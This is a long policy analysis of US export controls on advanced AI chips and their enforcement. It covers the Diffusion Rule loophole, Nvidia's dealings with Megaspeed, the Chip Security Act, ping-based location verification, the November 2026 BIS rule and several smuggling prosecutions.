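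In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licence requirements for advanced chips around the world and moved the existing requirements to a different part of the regulations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, but did not formally repeal it. Compliance staff at distributors then began to ask whether the older requirements had lapsed with the new rule, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Some Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere bought or received advanced chips during this period.

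The question became urgent on 29 May 2026, when an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance saying that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for such buyers. The word "continue" reflects the bureau's position that the requirement had applied without a break since 2023.

Tech Times cites Bloomberg reporting that administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had opened a loophole and whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times says the gap lasted about 18 months, but the guidance came only a little over 12 months after the decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

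Bill Huizenga, the Republican who had drawn the smuggling admission from Peters, was more concerned about the chips Chinese companies already had. At the July hearing he asked Kessler why the guidance said Chinese companies could keep any Blackwells they had obtained "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler answered that companies without a licence should disclose the violation themselves. Huizenga called this answer "a frickin' circle" and wanted the bureau to tell Chinese companies plainly that they could not keep the chips.

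Kessler's position is awkward whether or not the licence requirement lapsed. If it never lapsed, every unlicensed sale to these subsidiaries was a violation, and letting the buyers keep the chips would reward them. If it did lapse, the sales may have been lawful, in which case the bureau has nothing to punish. Even if the bureau's account is correct, a defendant could point to a year of official ambiguity. That is a serious problem for prosecutors, who have to prove in a criminal case that a violation was wilful.

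Warren found a related weakness in the rules for chip factories. In a letter to Kessler described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she wrote that Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring factories to presume that advanced chips need an export licence unless certain checks show otherwise. But that presumption relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Once the administration stopped enforcing that requirement, she argued, factories could again make advanced chips for unvetted middlemen in third countries.

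Warren wrote in July that BIS had been given every opportunity to fix the problem. In November, BIS issued a rule that restored earlier licence requirements and tightened the checks on chip factories, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Help from other governments

Smuggled chips usually leave the United States as an ordinary shipment to a third country, where American agents have no power to search a warehouse or arrest anyone and must depend on the local authorities. Kamlager-Dove told the February hearing that BIS had "gutted" the office that coordinates with foreign governments and with the bureau's few officers abroad. She said the bureau had also stopped helping other countries learn to identify and prosecute diversion after Secretary of State Marco Rubio froze foreign aid. She also complained about reduced training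 for American exporters.

She added that the United States couldn't expect countries to restrict their own industries or direct their police on its behalf while Trump was threatening "their core territorial and economic interests". She didn't name any country or investigation that had suffered. The effect probably varies widely by country. A quarrel with a European ally does little to help a smuggler whose chips go through Thailand or Malaysia, as in the case the Justice Department brought in November 2025. The loss of training and liaison staff could hurt enforcement more, because investigators need that help in the countries along the route.

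In July the administration loosened export controls on the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, making it easier to send Nvidia's chips there. Kessler defended the decision to Congress. The change may improve relations, but it also increases the number of chips abroad that need tracking.

Kamlager-Dove had already raised a different worry about the Emirates, alleging that the chairman of G42, an Emirati AI company, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in Trump's cryptocurrency company. She asked whether anyone could be sure that Trump would not interfere in an enforcement case against his business partners, and she had asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate the arrangement. She gave no example of Trump interfering in a case, and insiders did not publicly accuse Commerce leaders of impeding investigations until December.

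## The companies' case that sellers cannot police every resale

Chip companies say they cannot control what happens to their products after they sell them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government must work together to do so.

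### What a seller can see

Nvidia usually sells its chips to server makers, which build them into servers and racks and sell these to data centre companies, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*. Distributors may handle the goods in between. The data centre companies can later resell the machines, or rent out their computing power to customers Nvidia has never dealt with.

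Each company mainly knows the firms it buys from and sells to. Suppose a Singapore company orders 500 servers for a building in Malaysia, installs 400 and trucks the rest to a freight forwarder. The server maker's records show a completed sale of 500 servers, and Nvidia's records show only the chips it sold to the server maker. "The supply chain is very complicated," Huang told the senators, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

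Companies also fear large fines for honest mistakes. BIS began 2026 with cases that covered even technical matters such as record-keeping and "de minimis" calculations, according to *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape* (Edwards, 2026). These calculations determine whether a foreign-made product contains enough controlled American content to fall under US rules, and a company can get them wrong without meaning to evade anything.

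Fear of a large fine may also discourage a company from investigating its own sales. An investigation can turn a vague worry into evidence that a customer is diverting chips, and the company then has to stop selling and decide whether to report itself. Michael Ford, a trade consultant writing for the American Association of Exporters and Importers, advises companies to prepare for this before anything goes wrong, because prompt disclosure can greatly reduce the consequences.

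The companies' argument is more persuasive for cheap components than for AI servers. Nobody can follow a two-dollar microchip through six resellers. But the most advanced Nvidia chips are expensive, and server makers depend on Nvidia for them, so Nvidia could require the name of the final buyer before supplying them. It already gets some of this information, since it gave US officials a count of the chips that one data centre company had bought through Nvidia's partners, though the count turned out to be badly wrong.

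### When the law treats a seller as knowing

BIS can fine a company that ships a chip to China without the required licence, even if the company acted in good faith. A seller is less exposed when the first sale needs no licence. Until November 2026 a seller could generally send advanced chips to a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without one, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or the seller knew the chips would go on to China. If the buyer then smuggled them there, the buyer was liable, but the seller was liable only if it had "knowledge".

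Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly, and the same definition applies to "reason to know", a phrase that appears in many of the rules. Knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them, so a seller gains nothing by deliberately staying uninformed. As worded, however, the definition does not cover ordinary carelessness, because a seller that simply missed a clue has neither disregarded nor avoided it.

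Enforcement officials have some discretion to decide when a seller's conduct goes beyond carelessness. Carlson and Huneke (2025), in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*, wrote that BIS was emphasising a broader interpretation of knowledge, which allows more aggressive enforcement. According to a commentary on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, a good-faith error in classifying a product will not lead to a criminal prosecution, but going ahead despite a high probability of evasion will. That still leaves open a civil fine for the good-faith error.

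A seller's duty to investigate a buyer depends largely on red flags, the warning signs that BIS lists in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR. Examples include a buyer that is reluctant to say how it will use a product, an order that does not fit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that sees a red flag has to make inquiries, and if it can't resolve the doubt, it should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS. Without a red flag or a specific requirement elsewhere in the rules, exporters have no general duty under the guidance to check what a customer tells them, so the law largely supports the companies on this point.

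One red flag is usually weak evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a seller's 10,000 potential buyers are smugglers' fronts, and that its screening flags 90 of them along with 990 honest buyers. Only one in twelve flagged buyers is then a front. Refusing every flagged buyer would stop the 90 fronts but turn away 990 honest customers. The seller can do better by asking to inspect the goods. If half of the flagged fronts refuse an inspection, compared with 2% of the flagged honest buyers, about 70% of those who refuse are fronts, so the seller is arguably aware of a high probability that a buyer who refuses is a front.

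The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication in November, now requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any Chinese ownership or control. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Exporters to those countries can no longer argue that they had no reason to ask about their customers.

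The rule reflects part of the companies' argument. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the data centre takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to get the licence.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's admission

For years Nvidia said publicly that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. Huang told reporters in 2025 that he had seen no evidence of it. On 29 October 2026 he was still defending Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that the US government was investigating. He said in an interview reprinted in *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs [graphics processing units] and counted every one".

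Five weeks later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Two days earlier he had conceded the point under oath in an 11-hour private interview with members of two House committees. Gregory Meeks of the House Foreign Affairs Committee described that concession in a statement quoted in Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

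Huang conceded that smuggling happens, but not that Nvidia had broken the law or that Megaspeed was responsible. In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted products to a customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips".

The statement is about belief, so it could be true and Nvidia could still be liable. The legal test also covers a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion but has persuaded itself otherwise or avoided finding out. The word "customer" is also ambiguous. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly server makers, so the claim might be true of all of them but give little information about the data centres they supply. Huang separately said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted "to get to the bottom of this".

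### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region, though it normally bought finished servers from their manufacturers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times report that one affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November.

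Much of what is publicly known about Nvidia's checks comes from Bloomberg's reporting. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that reporting, and *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the government's eventual action.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The US government starts investigating whether Megaspeed is diverting chips to China | Forlini |
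| Later in 2024 or about then | Huang learns of the investigation | NPR |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Forlini |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list | Gioino |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Malaysian trade records | Stanciuc |
| November 2025 | Nvidia tells Bloomberg that its inventory checks found everything where it should be | Stanciuc |
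| November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List | Stanciuc |

Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because the company was unwilling to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes during a site visit. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We got the impression they did not want us to look." If so, Nvidia roughly followed the red-flag guidance, since it inspected a suspicious buyer and stopped selling after meeting a refusal.

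Nvidia also blocked Megaspeed 17 months before Commerce put the company on the Entity List, which happened some two and a half years after the investigation began. An Nvidia spokesman pointed out that in June 2025 Megaspeed was not on the list and Nvidia had received no "is-informed" notice about it. Nvidia says it asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Meeks, who is no ally of Nvidia, asked why the administration "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns".

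Investigators may have had good reason to keep quiet, since a public listing would have alerted a suspect. But their silence supports the companies' point that the government often knows things about buyers that sellers don't.

The events after June 2025 are harder to defend. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed, yet the Malaysian records show 17,544 new Nvidia chips arriving that November, worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. They may have come through server makers or other resellers. That would fit Huang's claim that Nvidia cannot control the chain, but it would also mean that the no-sell list either did not bind the companies that supplied Megaspeed or did not reach them. Commerce has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, but that would not obviously account for the new chips.

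Nvidia's public assurances look even worse. Five months after a customer refused to open boxes, the company told Bloomberg that everything was in place. The following month it said it had checked more warehouses holding previously uncounted hardware, but didn't say how many chips it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through its partners was 50,000 too low. None of this proves that the chips went to China, but it makes it hard to see how Huang could say in October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every one.

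Around August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that the company had ended its relationship with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, an executive there, according to a person familiar with the call. That and the boxes may both have played a part. But if the boxes were the reason, Nvidia had seen a serious warning sign by June 2025, months before it gave its reassurances.

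Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a sexual relationship from late 2024 to early 2026 with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he didn't believe that she was and gave her no sensitive information. The relationship was a compliance problem because it tied him personally to Megaspeed, a company whose sales his own staff were supposed to be scrutinising, and it continued after they had blocked those sales. He said his lawyers had advised him not to disclose it to the government. The tie does not seem to have protected Megaspeed from Nvidia's compliance staff, since he said that Teter decided to block the sales and that he himself learned the reason only that week.

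The senators found this ignorance hard to accept. Huang said "I don't know", "I don't recall" or something similar more than 50 times, by Forlini's count. In the House interview he could not say how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done or why it had stopped. The Democratic senator Catherine Cortez Masto told him she could not tell whether this was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Wilful blindness would matter more in court, because the EAR treats wilful avoidance as knowledge.

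Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors, according to Hendrix's transcript. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Republicans were no gentler. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Katie Britt suggested his mistakes reflected arrogance more than naivety, and that Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave Nvidia until 10 December to confirm that it had ordered staff to assemble its Megaspeed records, including compliance reports. Those records should be a more reliable guide than Huang's memory to what Nvidia's staff knew and when.

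### Larger fines and less help

The complaint about honest mistakes is stronger for smaller exporters, which have no global compliance team and have relied on the government to explain the rules. BIS used to put considerable effort into explaining them. During the Biden administration it said it would rather help companies comply "on the front end" than penalise them afterwards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New era for export enforcement likely to endure, official says*. It sent companies letters about red flags and suppliers, and published guidance for freight forwarders.

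In March 2025, Jeffrey Kessler told BIS officials at a closed meeting to cut back on conversations with industry and said that enforcement against China would increase significantly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* (2025). *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trumps BIS Shake Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) contrasts the bureau's earlier "extensive outreach" with a year in which many of its activities paused or slowed.

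The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticised the government for raising penalties while its training and outreach had slowed, in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026. Two months later, Powers (2026) set out four steps in *Mind the Gap*, drawn up by experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia, to keep the compliance burden manageable while Commerce concentrates on enforcement.

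Companies also complain about the licensing process. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports on a survey of American technology exporters that drew 31 substantive responses from senior compliance staff. The sample is small, and CSIS recruited it through three industry associations, so the survey is better evidence of what exporters complain about than of how common the problems are.

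David Peters's reply to the industry, that heavier penalties make companies invest in compliance, has some support among export advisers. The version of Carlson and Huneke's article published by ECTI, an export compliance training company, suggests that compliance teams use the penalties as "attention-grabbing reminders" of the return on their work.

Nvidia's conduct gives the deterrence argument some support. Huang told the senators that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia has also deployed software to help detect smuggling. But it made these changes amid a scandal, a criminal investigation of a major customer and the threat of subpoenas, so they are weak evidence of what a larger civil fine would have achieved.

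Fines give companies a reason to look for suspicious buyers, but BIS can also help companies find them by sending letters that name such buyers. A company that has received a letter can't later claim it didn't know about the buyer. These letters cost little compared with an investigation. They would not stop a seller that is knowingly helping smugglers, but they would make it easier to convict one.

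## The case for checks before and after shipment

Fines and prison sentences come after the chips have gone. A Chinese data centre can use a smuggled chip for years, and US agents have no power to seize it there. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want to prevent diversion, or at least detect it quickly.

In his opening statement at the February hearing, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Bill Huizenga said that in 2024 Huawei smuggled enough components out of TSMC for about 1.5 million of its best AI processors. The US government found out only because a technology blog noticed and told BIS. More than a year later, TSMC's penalty was still undecided and Huawei was still using the stockpile, which even a record fine would not remove from China.

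Better checks would also make fines more effective by raising the chance that smugglers receive one, which now depends heavily on tips and luck. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, but only those they already considered high-risk, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

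### The Chip Security Act

Huizenga's proposed solution is the Chip Security Act, which he introduced in the House in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The bill covers the export categories for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

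The bill's options for checks include inspections of the buyer's site, written assurances from companies and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Commerce would choose among them, and only one would be required, so the bill's effect depends heavily on the department. A smuggler's front company would readily sign a written assurance, but it would find a chip that reports its own location much harder to explain away.

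CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Senate version as requiring exporters to tell BIS if they obtained credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Companies would hold the data on chip locations and report only when they had such evidence, so the government would not get a live feed.

This has a weakness, because the company with the data may also have made the sale. It can also become unclear who is responsible when a chip changes hands several times. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by a research group at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be and report when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. The proposal answers much of the companies' complaint that each of them sees only its own part of the supply chain.

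Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes two simpler criticisms. First, the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a data centre that knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. Second, the bill sets a deadline of a year, which is a long time in AI. If Congress passed the bill at the end of December 2026, chips could still be exported without any mechanism until the end of 2027, although Commerce could act sooner.

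The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. In July senators moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, prompting China's government to protest, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators were expected to release the defence bill's final text that month.

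### How a chip can show where it is

The bill's toughest option is a "ping", a short message that a server sends to a chip, which must reply. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot be more than

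*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay means the chip can be at most 150 km farther away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than this maximum.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and a landmark there gets its reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 750 km of the landmark. It might be across the border in Malaysia, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

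The server learns much less from a slow reply. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Singapore. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and other landmarks can narrow the area further. But because the owner can always add delay and never remove it, the method can prove that a chip is near where it should be, but not that it is in China.

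This asymmetry makes the system hard to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, found delay-based methods the most promising because they are much harder to fake than GPS. They are less precise, but precise enough for export controls. Sending the messages through a computer in Malaysia would not help a smuggler, because the messages would still have to travel to the real chip and back. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the landmark, so that the device could answer in the chip's place.

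The smuggler's easier option is to keep the chip offline. It then sends no reply, just like a chip that is broken or still in its box, so inspectors would have to find out why it hadn't replied.

Even so, a chip's failure to respond can be a useful lead. In the earlier example of a company that orders 500 servers for Malaysia and installs only 400, the 400 would respond promptly and the other 100 would not, so an inspector would know which machines to ask for. Megaspeed reportedly presented Nvidia's staff with boxes that they could not open. A system that required every chip to report in would have listed the contents of those boxes as missing, whatever the company said was in them.

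CSET recommends this combination of pings and physical inspections, and expects it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. One is that a chip may already be in China by the time it fails to respond to a ping. The lead would then be useful mainly for refusing the buyer its next shipment.

Even accurate location data can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could be using one that is exactly where its licence says it should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be running an American company's regional cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

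### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia has built a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, for a different purpose. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service that maps a customer's processors, monitors them for faults and uses cryptography to check that the hardware is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

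On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. Nvidia now says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it assesses location using data from the servers and communication delays, which resembles the ping method.

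CSET's proposal and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence differ mainly in who controls them. Under CSET's proposal, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers, to avoid a conflict of interest. Fleet Intelligence belongs to Nvidia, which profits from the sales, and the customer runs the software. Nvidia has some leverage, since cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly join its monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). But a front company that buys servers from a reseller may not want to be an official partner.

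The tool's coverage is also limited so far. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 data centre processors, while BIS had approved almost nine times as many AI chips for sale to China alone.

Still, the tool weakens the industry's claim that tracking can't be done. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had said in technical discussions with him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Eighteen days after that interview, Nvidia made location checks compulsory for some customers.

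### Checks at the chip factory

Tracking Nvidia's products would not have stopped the diversion Huizenga described, because Huawei designed those chips itself and needed only a factory to make them. TSMC thought it was working for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, but the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which makes foundries (factories that make chips designed by other companies) presume that advanced chips need a licence. The presumption applies to orders from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. A foundry can overcome it only through one of several set routes, so it cannot avoid the presumption by asking no questions.

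The due-diligence rule's status became unclear once the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to demand that the government enforce the due-diligence rule. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration had announced it would not enforce that rule. Moolenaar is more cautious in his letter, arguing that the announcement "created ambiguity" about whether a factory such as TSMC could skip the checks when exporting to unapproved designers outside China. That ambiguity may discourage companies from spending money on checks about as much as repeal would.

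BIS addressed the matter three months later in a November rule that kept the presumption and narrowed the ways to overcome it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The November 2026 rule

That change was part of a much larger rule, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect when the government published it three days later. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS, 2026).

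The Commerce Department's licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil adds a check before shipment on the most common smuggling routes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Because the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Singapore company such as Megaspeed can't. If the rule had been in force a year earlier, someone would have had to apply to BIS for a licence before sending Megaspeed the 17,544 chips that reached Malaysia in November 2025.

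A licence requirement lets officials ask who the buyer is and refuse the export. It is less effective against a smuggler who lies convincingly on the application or moves to a country the requirement doesn't cover.

The other main change concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent. BIS decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia to train a model, even though it was forbidden to buy them.

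Under the new rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customers are foreign companies with a parent based in one of those places. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is itself an export.

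"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS also uses to license individual chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be adequate for running finished models but awkward for training a large one, because training works best when the chips can exchange data quickly.

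The requirement applies even to chips built into a foreign-made product, because the rule removes the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already supplying significant computing power to covered companies must have a licence to continue |

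Under the rule, a data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, software that chooses which videos or products to show a user.

The rule may face a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals "contestable", and Nvidia has urged Congress to explicitly authorise the controls on remote access. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably argue that it had done nothing wrong.

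Licences and pings would both miss some things employees know, such as who is really behind a data centre's largest account. One of the defence-bill amendments that never reached a House vote would have rewarded whistleblowers for such information, but the idea has attracted much less attention than tracking.

### Privacy, cost and lost sales

Opponents of the Chip Security Act have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read people's messages. The comparison is weak on privacy, because a chip that answers a ping reveals its identity and rough location but nothing about the data it is processing. Security is a more serious concern, since any software that has to answer outside messages gives hackers one more thing to attack. Some data centres keep their most sensitive machines off the internet for that reason and might need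 inspections instead, which the bill would allow.

Foreign buyers may distrust the feature even if it is harmless. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. A Chinese competitor could easily advertise chips that don't report to anyone, though for now Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by enough to limit that threat.

IAPS found that a software-only version looked feasible and relatively cheap. CSET calls the cost of its fuller system "feasible but non-trivial", which is compatible with the IAPS finding because CSET's system adds independent servers and physical inspections. CSET expects pings to become cheaper than relying on inspections as the number of chips grows. It would also let companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require any of them. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise offers policymakers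 a choice of checks that could be in place in about a year, the same period the bill allows.

Sales are already being lost, though more to licensing and Nvidia's own caution than to tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he also said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This suggests a workable bargain in which buyers who accept tracking get their licences faster.

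Nvidia has reportedly gone further than the law in one respect, telling foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). One reaction was that the requirement "will definitely hurt business". Some of that business is what the controls are meant to stop, so not every lost sale is a cost of the policy.

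None of these measures does much about chips already sold. The Chip Security Act would apply to a chip abroad only when it next changed hands or crossed a border. Nvidia could offer tracking software for older models, and legitimate owners might install it to keep access to new ones, but a smuggler has no reason to. The November rule reaches some existing data centres, because it covers the services they sell to Chinese companies. A Blackwell chip already running in China would be unaffected.

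## How much smuggling there is and how it works

David Peters gave Congress no figure for the amount of smuggling, so any figure has to come from court cases, news investigations and a few estimates by researchers. The court cases show in detail how smugglers operate but are a poor guide to how many chips get through.

### The main prosecutions

Since Peters cited the Texas and Florida cases in February, the Justice Department has brought two much larger ones, in New York and California.

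In the Texas investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. (The H100 is slightly older but of the same generation.) More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison.

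Hao Global should have looked odd to a supplier. According to Covering Katy, a local news site, Hsu founded the company in 2014, but it did no business until a decade later, when he began buying chips while operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Its supplier was in North Carolina, so the first sale was domestic and needed no export licence.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the Texas investigation. They allege that Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, used straw buyers to obtain Nvidia chips that were supposedly for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts.

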